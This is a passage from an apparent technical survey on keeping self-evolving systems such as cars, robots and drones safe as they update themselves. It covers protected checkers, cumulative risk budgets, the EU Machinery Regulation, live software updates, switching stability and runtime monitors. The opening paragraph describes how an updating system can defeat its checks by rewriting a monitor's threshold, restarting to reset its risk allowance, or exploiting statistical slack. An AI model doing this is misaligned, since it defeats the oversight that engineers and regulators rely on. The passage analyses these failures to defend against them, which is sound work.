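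The simplest way for an update to defeat a check is to rewrite it, for example by lowering the monitor's required distance from 39 metres to 30. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, its test data and the record of risk already used in a protected layer that no update may alter. Their rules also cover restarts that reset the count of past changes and so give the system its risk allowance a second time. A system may also get past a check without altering it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on the same method, warns of a proposer that exploits any slack in the statistics.

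 The protection also has a price, since a system under this constraint cannot improve its own checker, however poor the checker is.

### Behaviour and changes, certainty and probability

The constraints on the fallback, the assumptions and the time limit restrict behaviour, and a system can break them without changing. The other three restrict changes, and neither kind can replace the other. In the motorway trace, "always keep enough distance" restricts behaviour and "no driving before the check" restricts changes.

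A monitor can often check a constraint on behaviour by reading the trace, but checking a constraint on changes usually requires information the trace does not contain, such as the new version's safe set or a list of the files an update would overwrite. The checker needs this information before the change takes effect.

All the constraints except the risk budget are absolute as written, so a single breach is enough for the verdict "violated". The risk budget is probabilistic, and no single drive can violate it. An unsafe change in the third week does not prove that the risk was higher than the 5 per cent budget. Engineers have to calculate compliance from evidence about the checks.

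In practice, the absolute constraints are probabilistic too. The follower is certain to stop in time only if its brakes deliver 6 m/s², and brakes sometimes fail. Suppose that at each change, each of the five absolute constraints has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 5 in 100,000, so each change uses that much of the risk budget. Over 520 changes, the total is at most 2.6 per cent.

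### How small risks add up

Suppose a car installs an update every week, and each update has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsafe. In ten years the car installs 520 updates. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one update is unsafe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. Simply adding the risks gives 5.2 per cent, which is an upper limit whether or not they are independent.

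More frequent changes use up a budget much faster. A car that changed itself ten times a second at the same risk per change could expect its first unsafe change after about 17 minutes. The kind of loop also affects how many cars an unsafe change reaches. If a fleet of 10,000 cars receives the same weekly update through the long loop, the whole fleet has a 5 per cent chance of getting an unsafe update at some point in the ten years. If each car makes its own weekly change in the short loop, the fleet makes 5.2 million changes, of which about 520 will be unsafe, each in a single car.

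Even a rate of one bad update in 10,000 would be hard to establish from experience. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher would require about 30,000 updates without a bad one, which would take about 577 years at one update a week.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study a related problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They consider diagnostic software whose manufacturer keeps proposing new versions. Approval rules often let a new version be slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. Over many approvals these losses can add up, as the 0.02-second delays did on the motorway. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

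Comparing every version with the original limits how far an acceptable version can fall, but a test with a fixed error rate will still eventually let a bad version through if the manufacturer tries often enough. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies of this sort. Policies that limited the expected number or proportion of bad approvals controlled it without greatly reducing the approval of good versions. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same.

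The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also expects decisions to take account of the cumulative effect of changes, each of which should add at most a small risk. When a plant bundles several changes, it should not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones. A simple sum of the risks would not reveal such an offset. For the motorway car, better handling of a fallen tree would not make up for worse handling of ordinary braking.

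### A shrinking allowance and what it costs

Dividing a 5 per cent budget equally among 520 changes allows each a risk of about 1 in 10,400. But this works only if someone knows the number of changes in advance, which is unlikely for a system that decides for itself when to change. Wu and colleagues offer a rule with no such limit. The k-th change to undergo a test gets an allowance of

δ / [k(k + 1)],

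where δ is the total budget. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most of the terms cancel when added together. The first K allowances come to δ × K/(K + 1), which is always less than δ. The probability of ever adopting a bad change cannot exceed the sum of the allowances, so it stays below δ however long the system runs. The tests need not be independent of one another, but each must keep to its own error rate given everything that led to that candidate.

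A smaller allowance requires stronger evidence. The table uses a formula from Wu and colleagues for one simple test that compares the old and new versions on randomly drawn cases. It shows how many comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a new version that really is two percentage points better, with a total budget of 5 per cent.

| Change tested | Allowed chance of wrongly accepting it | Comparisons |
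|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 126,000 |
| 520th | 0.00002% | 149,000 |

The last change needs about two and a half times as much evidence as the first, though its allowance is 135,000 times smaller. That increase is tolerable if evidence is plentiful. The size of the improvement matters more, because a version only one point better needs four times as much evidence at every change.

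If the amount of evidence cannot grow, the system accepts fewer good changes. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a modest improvement was 28.7 per cent at a fixed error rate of 5 per cent. At the smaller error rate allowed for the tenth attempt, the chance was 4.6 per cent, and a better test could have raised it to at most 14.6 per cent with the same data.

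Their experiments give mixed evidence on whether the budget is worthwhile. In one, a system repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program. With only a quick screening test, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the shrinking budget it adopted none, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A careful test with a fixed 5 per cent error rate also let through no bad changes, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations than the shrinking budget. In simulated runs with noisier evidence, the budget reduced errors from between 3 and 4 per cent of runs with the fixed rate to about 0.2 per cent. Almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect rather than harmful ones, and the system finished with lower performance because it rejected more improvements.

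Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, shows how many safe changes a strict check can reject. The paper considers a gate that uses a few measured features to classify changes as safe or unsafe and lets through only those it classifies as safe. Suppose the gate gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A threshold high enough to let through only one in a million unsafe changes lets through only about 87 in a million safe ones. The same calculation for 520 weekly updates and a total risk budget of 5 per cent lets through fewer than two updates on average, even if all 520 are safe.

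A gate that requires a proof can avoid this trade-off. If its proofs are sound, it never accepts an unsafe change, so it uses none of the budget and can keep accepting good changes at a steady rate. In Scrivens's comparison, such a gate accepts about 500,000 changes in a million steps. One simple version relies on a limit on how much behaviour can change for a given change in the parameters. If a car has 6 metres to spare, and one unit of change in its weights can never reduce the gap by more than 2 metres, then any change of less than 3 units is safe. The next change must fit within the remaining margin. The 2-metre limit is difficult to prove. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens's gate accepted 35 per cent of safe changes, but on the full set of adjustable parameters its guarantee depended on estimated limits rather than proven ones.

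Collecting more evidence for each change is another option, as the table of comparisons suggests, because it reduces the overlap between the two bell curves. Neither approach resolves the case where the system's own changes alter the data it uses to judge them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* leaves open whether the total bound still holds in that case. Its method can also refuse every change indefinitely, which keeps the risk budget intact but stops the system from evolving.

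The bound of Wu and colleagues covers changes that fail to improve a chosen score, but they state that it does not limit catastrophic losses. It would therefore not rule out a regression in a rare but deadly situation.

### May a system drop a safety property?

All six constraints take the safety properties as given. Mallozzi calls such properties invariants and wants them to hold however the system adapts. In his design, a learning component proposes actions and a monitor blocks any that would violate an invariant. But Vassev and Hinchey suggested in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* (2017) that an evolving system might deal with safety properties it no longer needs because the related hazards have permanently disappeared.

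The case for dropping properties is that an obsolete rule can do harm. Suppose a car must stay below 80 km/h while it tows a trailer, because the trailer may start to sway. Once the driver unhitches the trailer, the limit protects nobody, and keeping to it on a motorway may cause faster cars to hit the car from behind. Unnecessary rules also leave the car fewer permitted actions in an emergency, and with enough of them, every possible action may break one.

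On the other hand, the system is poorly placed to judge whether a hazard has gone. A year without a near miss may mean that the hazard has disappeared or that the rule is working. No amount of driving can confirm that the hazard will never return, because that is a claim about every future step, as the distance rule is. Dropping a necessary rule is also a worse mistake than keeping a useless one, because it may kill someone, while a useless rule usually wastes time.

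Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge the danger. They describe an AI that stops detecting certain hazards because its criteria have evolved, and a spam filter that learns incorrectly when its user deletes messages after reading them. They also argue that safety must hold within a set range of adaptation, and that the range should change only under human control. Mallozzi accepts that requirements can change at run time, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

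Designers can remove much of the remaining need for a system to rewrite its own safety properties by writing the hazard into the property as a condition. "If a trailer is attached, stay below 80 km/h" can remain in force permanently because it restricts the car only while a trailer is attached. The car needs a reliable trailer sensor, but not permission to rewrite its rules. This works only if the designers foresaw that the hazard could disappear.

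Nuclear regulation offers a sensible model for revising safety rules. Plant operators may ask to remove a requirement they consider unnecessary, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects them to consider why it was imposed, and its staff review the request. A self-evolving car could likewise report that a rule seems obsolete and leave the decision to people. This is slower than letting the car decide, but a rule that has been useless for months can usually stay in place for a few more weeks. The case for keeping safety properties fixed rather than allowing revision is therefore stronger when the machine would decide alone than when someone outside it decides.

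### What the EU will require of self-evolving machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation directly addresses self-evolving behaviour. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers industrial robots and many other machines, but not cars, which are subject to vehicle-update rules instead.

For control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy, there are three special demands:

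- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A warehouse robot may learn a faster route, for example, but not one through an aisle that its manufacturer reserved for people.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

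Other requirements apply to control systems in general. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. A log of interventions and new safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

The limit on movement is the easiest of these to monitor, since it is an ordinary safety property, G (the machine is inside its space). It is also weak on its own, because a robot arm can stay within its space and still hit somebody who reaches in. The records help investigators and regulators after the fact but do not prevent harm. The regulation does not specify how quickly correction must work. If a correction takes an hour and the hazard develops in a second, the machine needs some other protection in the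 meantime.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A third party must also assess such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, but the assessment then covers only those systems. A robot does not fall into this category merely because it learns, for example, to stack boxes more neatly.

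The table compares the regulation with the six constraints.

| Constraint | Closest demand in the regulation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state at the moment of change | Parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way that could create a hazard | Partial: no explicit test of the machine's state |
| Fallback within reach | Emergency stop available at all times, with exceptions | Close, where stopping is safe |
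| Valid assumptions | Risk assessment covers foreseeable evolution | Partial: the assessment looks ahead from the time of sale |
| Enough time to react | Guards stay locked until the danger has passed | Close, but specific to guards |
| Protected check | Protection of safety software against corruption; no hazardous changes to rules | Close |
| Risk budget | None that sums risk over successive changes | Missing |

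The lack of a limit on total risk matters most for machines that change often, because a manufacturer could show that each change carries an acceptably small risk without having to add the risks together.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, will add to these demands. It makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add requirements from the EU's AI Act to the regulation, including those on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Monitoring after sale could bring the regulation closer to the constraint on assumptions. The regulation itself will still apply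 from 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms.

The regulation defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that learned from data before sale and has not changed since would count. The answer may decide whether its manufacturer needs a third-party assessment. The risk assessment has to cover only hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. A machine that changes in ways its designers did not list can develop hazards that the assessment did not cover, and the main protection left is then the general ban on changes that could create a hazard. To enforce that ban, the machine would need to recognise such a change before making it.

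## Keeping a system safe during the change itself

A system can fail while switching from one good version to another, because old and new parts run together for a time and neither version's safety evidence covers that combination. *On Formalisms for Dynamic Reconfiguration of Dependable Systems* (2014) considers lengthy changes during which old tasks keep running, and describes predicting the system's behaviour in that interval as still a challenge. The interval matters for the car on the motorway because the car ahead may brake hard during it.

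### How a running program receives an update

Dynamic software updating replaces parts of a program without stopping it. Operators of servers use it to install security patches without cutting off their users. Applied to the follower's planner, it would go like this:

1. The updater chooses a moment, such as the end of a planning cycle.
2. It brings the planner to rest, along with any component that is in the middle of an exchange with it.
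3. It translates the old planner's stored data into the form the new planner expects.
4. It starts the new planner and redirects sensor data and requests from the braking software to it.
5. If the new planner fails, the updater puts the old one back.

The timing of an update matters because a cycle that begins in old code and ends in new code can go wrong even if both versions are correct. Suppose the old planner measures the gap from a camera behind the windscreen, then subtracts two metres for the bonnet, while the new one expects gaps measured from the bumper. If the update takes effect between the measurement and the subtraction, the planner overestimates the gap by two metres. *A Calculus of Consistent Component-based Software Updates* (2010) describes how the update's author can guard against this by specifying safe update points or marking blocks of code that must run entirely on one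 version.

*The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) introduced quiescence, the classic condition for a component to be at rest. A component is quiescent if it has no exchange of its own under way and will not start one, and if no other component has started or will start an exchange that needs it. The condition therefore restricts neighbouring components too. To make the planner quiescent, the updater must stop the braking software from requesting instructions from it.

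Tranquillity is a weaker condition that disturbs the system less. The planner must still be idle, but its neighbours may continue their exchanges, unless an exchange has already used the planner and may need it again. The updater can then replace the planner between two requests from the braking software. However, the planner stops being tranquil as soon as another request arrives, and in a busy system it may never become tranquil. Quiescence is more dependable because the planner reaches it once its neighbours stop starting exchanges that need it and finish those under way.

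The next step is to carry over the old planner's data. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (Shen and Bazzi, 2015) defines a state mapping as a function that takes the old program's internal state and the step it has reached, and returns a state and a step of the new program. The result is a "hybrid execution", which starts in the old program and continues in the new one. The mapping changes nothing outside the program and cannot alter past inputs and outputs.

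A mistake in the mapping can be dangerous. Suppose the old planner stores the speed of the car ahead in km/h and the new one in m/s. If the mapping copies 108 without converting it, the new planner will calculate that the car ahead needs more than 700 metres to stop and reduce the required gap to zero. Some data have no exact counterpart in the new version. If the old planner counted the frames in which brake lights were visible and the new one stores a probability of braking, the mapping has to estimate that probability or let the new planner start without it.

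Switching to a new component also means redirecting everything that depends on the old one. *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (2026) describes a helicopter that runs two copies of its guidance-and-control commander at once, one active and one backup. After a critical failure, the backup takes over immediately. Some of the navigation software's actions depend on the active commander's state, so the designers had to redirect that dependency to the backup after the swap.

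Rollback is simplest before the new version has acted. If the new planner runs for ten seconds and then fails, the old planner's saved traffic data are ten seconds out of date. Either the updater needs a second mapping, from new state to old, or the old planner must keep receiving sensor data in the background. The 2010 calculus handles failed updates through compensation, which means taking further actions to make up for earlier ones. This works for a payment that a shop can refund, but not for a car that has braked too late.

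### Waiting for a quiet moment

In *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, Hayden, Saur and colleagues measured how long six server programs took to come fully to rest. Each program runs several threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side), and all of them had to reach an update point. The researchers changed an average of 22 lines per program, partly to interrupt threads that were waiting for input. The table gives the median time under load, in milliseconds, from when the first thread reached an update point to when the last one did.

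| Program | With interruptions | With update points only |
|---|---|---|
| Apache httpd (web server) | 0.185 | 0.230 |
| Icecast (audio streaming) | 105 | 954 |
| Iperf (network measurement) | 0.193 | never |
| Memcached (data caching) | 0.166 | never |
| Space Tyrant (online game) | 0.426 | 20.6 |
| Suricata (intrusion detection) | 0.503 | 68.1 |

Most of these pauses would be harmless in a car, since the follower travels only 1.5 centimetres in half a millisecond. Even Icecast's 105-millisecond pause, added to a response time of 0.5 seconds, would raise the required distance to about 43.4 metres, still within the 45-metre gap. A pause of 954 milliseconds would raise it to almost 80 metres. But these pause times are medians of 11 runs, and a safety argument needs an upper limit on the pause. Hayden and colleagues also did not install any updates or test what happens when a client stalls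 halfway through a request.

An updater that waits for a function to finish before replacing it can never replace a program's main function, which runs until the program ends. *On the free, safe, and timely execution of component-based systems* (2015) considers halting components unsuitable for real-time applications because tasks would miss their deadlines. In *From Global to Local Quiescence*, Rommel, Dietrich and colleagues avoid stopping the whole program by letting each thread switch to the new code separately. This shortens the pause but lengthens the period when some threads run new code while others still run the old.

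On a motorway, a safe update depends on the traffic as well as the software. The planner may be idle between cycles ten times a second, but the update that slows the response to 0.8 seconds needs a gap of 52 metres, and the follower has 45. In *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, Macktoobian and Wonham (2022) work backwards from a state in which a system may switch to determine whether the system is guaranteed to reach such a state in finitely many steps. The follower may have no such guarantee, because other drivers can keep moving into the space it opens up.

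The simplest solution is to wait until the car is parked. This works for most long-loop updates, though the car runs the old version for some hours longer. But a short-loop change meant to help the car through the fog it is driving in has to be made during the drive.

Another option is to run both versions side by side. Pina (2016) describes how systems that cannot stop use their redundant hardware, which is there for fault tolerance, to update some machines while the rest keep running. A car with two computers could start the new planner on the second one, feed it live sensor data until it has tracked traffic for a while, and hand over between cycles. That would remove much of the need to translate data. But if the second computer is also the car's spare, a fault in the first during the update could leave the car without a fallback.

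### What counts as a correct update

An update can run without crashing and still be wrong. Shen and Bazzi study programs whose users and partner programs do not change at the same time, so the new version has to keep serving the old ones. They call a hybrid execution backward compatible if it meets three conditions:

- The old program is not in an error state when the update happens.
- The inputs and outputs of the whole execution satisfy the old program's specification.
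- The new program keeps all the old inputs, outputs and external states, and may add others.

Few programs have a written specification, so Shen and Bazzi infer one from the old program's behaviour and make exceptions for bug fixes. They allow six kinds of change. The new program may behave exactly as before, or accept new inputs while treating old ones as before. It may continue where the old program crashed or hung, or stop where the old one produced erroneous output. It may also word its output differently without changing the meaning, or rule out faulty internal states, such as variables with no defined value.

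They examined by hand every changed function in successive releases of three server programs to find out how common such changes are. About 32 per cent of the functions contained at least one change of a recognised type. One release of Icecast contributed 154 of these roughly 480 functions, and without it the share falls to about 25 per cent. A function can also contain other changes, so neither figure is the proportion of updates that are safe.

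This definition is too strict for a car. A planner updated to brake earlier in low sun gives a different output for the same input, so the update qualifies only if engineers can present the change as a bug fix. The definition is also too lax, because Shen and Bazzi's specifications ignore how quickly an output appears. An update that slows the response from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds therefore counts as unchanged behaviour. The first condition is also a problem, because no algorithm can recognise every error state, and a car may be updating itself because something has gone wrong.

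Correctness can also concern a system's structure over a series of changes. In *Checking Properties along Multiple Reconfiguration Paths for Component-Based Systems*, Hufflen (2017) writes the possible sequences of changes as a regular expression, a compact notation that allows alternatives and repetitions. A program turns the expression into an automaton and checks a temporal property along its paths. For example, it can check that once a web server has added a cache, the cache stays connected to the component that handles requests.

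Hufflen's check runs at design time on a model of the changes. It can compare several possible futures, but it covers only sequences that engineers have written down. Hufflen excludes changes caused by totally unexpected events, and a self-evolving car would need run-time checks for such changes.

To save time, the method explores shared parts of the paths only once, which can produce a wrong answer if the property contains "or". Suppose a car's braking software must always be connected to the radar or the camera, and starts with both. The planned change disconnects either the camera or the radar, and then disconnects the camera. If the method first checks the path that starts with the camera, the radar stays connected and the property holds. On the path that starts with the radar, it then skips the final step because it has already examined that part of the automaton, and misses that the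 brakes end up with no sensor. Hufflen therefore bars "or" and "not" from the formulas.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

Even if every version is sound and the data carry over perfectly, switching between versions can make a system unstable. A controller is stable if it brings any deviation, such as an error in the gap or the speed, back towards zero. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews the mathematics of systems that alternate between stable controllers.

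TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, contains a standard example with two deviations, x and y. Their rates of change, x′ and y′, depend on which controller is active:

- Controller 1: x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −100x − y, so its matrix A₁ has rows (−1, 10) and (−100, −1).
- Controller 2: x′ = −x + 100y and y′ = −10x − y, so its matrix A₂ has rows (−1, 100) and (−10, −1).

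Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i, and the negative real part makes each controller stable on its own. The point (x, y) circles zero about five times a second, and each lap is 18 per cent smaller than the last. Now suppose controller 1 acts whenever x and y have opposite signs, and controller 2 acts whenever they have the same sign.

| Time in seconds | Controller just used | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
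| 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 82 | 0 |

The deviation grows 82-fold in a fifth of a second. Each controller moves the point around a stretched ellipse, and this rule uses each controller only while it is moving the point away from zero. Testing the controllers separately would not reveal the problem, and testing fixed blends of them might not either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes systems in which every such blend is stable but some periodic switching is unstable.

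This kind of instability requires repeated switching, so a single weekly update cannot cause it. It can occur if a car alternates between versions as the weather changes, repeatedly switches to its fallback and back, or adjusts its weights between sensor frames.

One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that is positive everywhere except at zero and falls under every controller. For linear systems like this one, Shorten and colleagues report that such a function exists exactly when the system is stable under every switching pattern. Engineers usually look for one of the form V = xᵀPx, where x now stands for all the deviations together. They need a positive definite matrix P for which AᵀP + PA is negative definite for every controller's matrix A. This requires the full matrices of the new controller and every other controller it may alternate with, so engineers cannot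 complete the check until the new controller exists. The search also becomes ineffective with very many controllers, and failing to find a function of this form does not prove that the system is unstable.

The other remedy is a minimum time between switches, or dwell time. It requires only a separate Lyapunov function for each controller, the rate at which each function falls, and a limit on the ratio between them. In the example, V₁ = 10x² + y² and V₂ = x² + 10y² both work, and each falls as e^(−2t) while its controller runs. At a switch, changing from one function to the other increases the value at most tenfold. The deviation therefore shrinks overall if 10e^(−2τ) < 1, so each controller must run for more than (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse proved that switching only has to be slow on average, so a few quick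 switches don't make the system unstable. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives a way to compute the Lyapunov functions and a lower bound on the average dwell time together.

A strict dwell time conflicts with the need for a fallback, since a car whose new version misbehaves cannot wait a full second before dropping it. A better rule would allow a switch to the fallback at any time and delay only the switch back. In the example, staying in the fallback for at least 2.3 seconds would offset both switches.

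Neither remedy applies directly to a neural network, which has no single matrix. Stability alone also does not prevent a crash, because a stable controller may overshoot before it settles. For example, a following car that overshoots by 50 metres when the gap is 45 metres hits the car ahead.

### Changing a drone's mission in flight

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) describes a way to give a flying drone new goals that its designers did not foresee, with guarantees about both the transition and the new mission. In the opening scenario, a drone is filming from high altitude when a person in a red jacket is reported missing. While it flies on, staff write a new mission to search the area at low altitude and prepare a software module that detects red. They also write transition requirements: the drone must not attach the module while the camera is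 in use, and the camera must point downwards before the search starts.

The user divides the map into cells, describes the drone's possible actions as an automaton and states the goals in temporal logic. A program on a ground laptop then performs controller synthesis, which means constructing a controller that meets the goals whatever the uncontrolled events in the model do. For an update, the program works with four events:

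- *hotSwap*: the new controller replaces the old one. This may happen at any moment.
- *stopOld*: the old mission's rules cease to apply.
- *reconfig*: the drone adds or removes software modules, and its map may change.
- *startNew*: the new mission's rules begin to apply.

The resulting controller must keep the old safety rules until *stopOld*, obey the transition requirements throughout, and satisfy the new mission from *startNew* on. Once *hotSwap* occurs, the other three events must eventually follow. The old mission's unfinished tasks lapse unless the user writes a requirement to keep them.

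The drone keeps flying during the calculation, so nobody can predict what it will be doing at *hotSwap*. The program also builds a function that gives the new controller a starting state for every state the old one could be in. In one example, a drone is carrying two packages to the old mission's drop-off location. If the new controller takes over before the drop, the drone keeps the packages, because the new mission sends them elsewhere. If it takes over after the drop, it continues with whatever the drone has picked up since. When the new rules also forbid carrying three packages at once, the controller completes the old drop-off and the next pick-up before it switches missions.

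By default, at least one mission's rules must apply at all times. This is impossible if the missions contradict each other. For example, the old mission may require a drone to patrol one side of an area and stay off the other, while the new mission reverses the sides. The user then has to allow an interval when neither set of rules applies and specify what the drone may do then, such as cross only along the bottom edge. Without any transition requirements, the drone could do anything during that interval.

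Zudaire and colleagues tried four changes of mission. The real flights used a small quadcopter, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0.

| Old mission | New mission | Flight | Cells | Time to calculate the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol two areas | Patrol two others, with different no-fly zones | real | 163 | 7.4 s |
| Map an area | Map half of it, because the battery is draining too fast | simulated plane | 1,251 | 1.8 s |
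| Watch for fire from two places | Cover a suspicious area, then return | simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 36.8 s |
| Patrol at high altitude | Patrol low and look for red objects | real | 48 | 15 s |

All four updates took effect in flight, and the researchers checked informally that the drone behaved as they intended. In the first update, the drone dropped the old rules while inside a zone that the new mission forbade, and adopted the new rules only after leaving it. In the fire mission, the drone made a full turn on the spot that the transition didn't need, because no requirement ruled it out. Extra manoeuvres are harmless in an empty sky, but unexpected braking on a motorway would be dangerous.

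These experiments used one vehicle at a time, and the method treats each reconfiguration as an indivisible step. The guarantee covers the order of events in the model, so it applies to the real drone only if the drone behaves as modelled. If an event occurs that the controller does not allow for, a preset fallback controller takes over.

Other work gains speed or firmer limits by restricting what may change. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) prepares controllers in advance for foreseen changes, such as from a day patrol to a night patrol, and can therefore give a worst-case transition time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) computes a safety controller for each basic rule beforehand and combines them as the rules in force change. A combined controller can reach a state where no action satisfies all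 the rules, so the method must remove the actions that lead there. More generally, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) still lists keeping provable guarantees when the task, the robot or its surroundings change as a central open challenge.

### From drones to cars

Transition requirements are the part of the drone study most useful for road vehicles. For the slower planner, the requirement would allow *startNew* only when the gap is at least 51.6 metres. A gap of that size satisfies both versions' distance rules, so the car never needs an interval without rules. If the car drives 1 m/s slower than the one ahead, it gains the missing 6.6 metres in about seven seconds.

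The requirement that an update must eventually finish is less suitable for a car. It sets no deadline, so a monitor could never find it violated, and a car would need a time limit. It also does not allow an update to be cancelled once it has begun. If another driver moves into the gap, the follower should be able to cancel the update and keep the old version.

The drone also had advantages over a car. A quadcopter can hover while its software changes, and the trials had no other traffic. On a motorway, every other driver can cause uncontrolled events, and a model made of cells and events leaves out braking distances, so engineers would have to prove those separately. Cars also don't carry trained operators who could write transition requirements during the drive, so the manufacturer would have to write them before anyone knew what the updates would contain. This is feasible for the distance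 rule, which needs only the new version's response time and braking limits, but much harder for an update that gives the car an ability nobody planned for.

Even the distance rule affects both the planner and the monitor, which has to raise its limit from 39.1 to 51.6 metres no later than *startNew*.

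## Monitors whose requirements, assumptions or own models change

When the follower's distance limit rises, its monitor must check a new requirement. A monitor can also go out of date while its requirement stays the same, either because the requirement rests on assumptions about the road that no longer hold or because the monitor is a trained model that learned from situations unlike the current one.

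### Watching the assumptions behind a proof

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, verified a model of a delivery robot and then built a monitor for what the verification took for granted. Their property, passive safety, forbids any collision while the robot is moving. The robot brakes when its distance from an oncoming obstacle falls to

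d = (v + u)t + m

where v is the robot's speed, t its braking time, u the highest speed it assumes an obstacle can have, and m a margin that the researchers chose by experiment. A model checker confirmed that the modelled robot stops in time as long as no obstacle moves faster than u.

In the paper's illustration, the robot assumes a top obstacle speed of 0.2, and the obstacles in the design-time model never exceed 0.15, so the proof succeeds. At run time they reach 0.25. The robot has not changed, but the proof no longer covers it. The monitor detects that the speed is above 0.2, and the robot brakes to a safe state. An increase to 0.19 would not have triggered the monitor, because that is still below the assumed maximum.

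In simulations, this prevented collisions in some conditions that the proof did not cover, but collisions still happened when obstacles moved much faster than assumed. They also happened when the robot reacted only to obstacles very close to it, even if the speed assumption was true. Small breaches of that assumption are survivable because a safety margin can absorb the extra distance. If braking takes two seconds, an obstacle moving at 0.2 m/s covers 40 centimetres in that time and one moving at 0.25 m/s covers 50, so a margin of 10 centimetres is enough. At 0.5 m/s the obstacle covers a metre, and the extra 60 centimetres exceeds that margin.

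An assumption monitor helps only if it detects a breach early enough. The car on the motorway can estimate how slippery the road is before it needs to brake hard, and it can measure its own response time in every cycle. But it can find out how hard the car ahead can brake only when that car brakes hard, which may be too late. Someone also has to know what the breach undermines. To record this, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links each assumption monitor to a claim in the system's assurance case.

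### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

A learned perception system depends on the scene resembling those in its training and tests, an assumption that cannot be expressed as a single number. The dependability cage, an architecture developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, combines a monitor for correct behaviour with one for unfamiliar situations.

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, built only the behaviour monitor. It checked that the camera images were sharp enough and that laser sensors detected no obstacle in a zone around the vehicle. The zone grew as the vehicle sped up. Once the researchers had tuned the system, the vehicle stopped at least a metre short of a stationary obstacle on a test track, at roughly 5 to 20 km/h. A remote operator could let the vehicle continue more slowly with a smaller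 zone, for example through a narrow stretch of road. This relaxes the requirement, but only at a person's request, and the lower speed compensates for the smaller zone.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) added the monitor for unfamiliar scenes and tested both it and the behaviour monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The behaviour monitor compares the objects reported by a camera-based model and a laser-based one. When the researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box, the camera model reported a truck and the laser model reported no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote among several models, but with only two, the monitor could not determine which was right.

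To test the other monitor, a person lay down in the road. The training data contained no pedestrians in that position, so the monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the test. The model now recognised the pedestrian, the monitor raised no flag, and the car made no emergency stop.

Aslam and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the model recognises people lying down in general. But the retraining also removed a layer of protection, so the person's safety now depends on the perception model recognising them and the planner avoiding them. Repeating one scene does not show that the model would recognise somebody lying at another angle or in dark clothes. Retraining could also lead the monitor to classify such scenes as familiar without making the perception model much better at handling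 them. The tests were qualitative, covered each monitor separately and did not include the planned switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning.

### Changing a requirement halfway through a check

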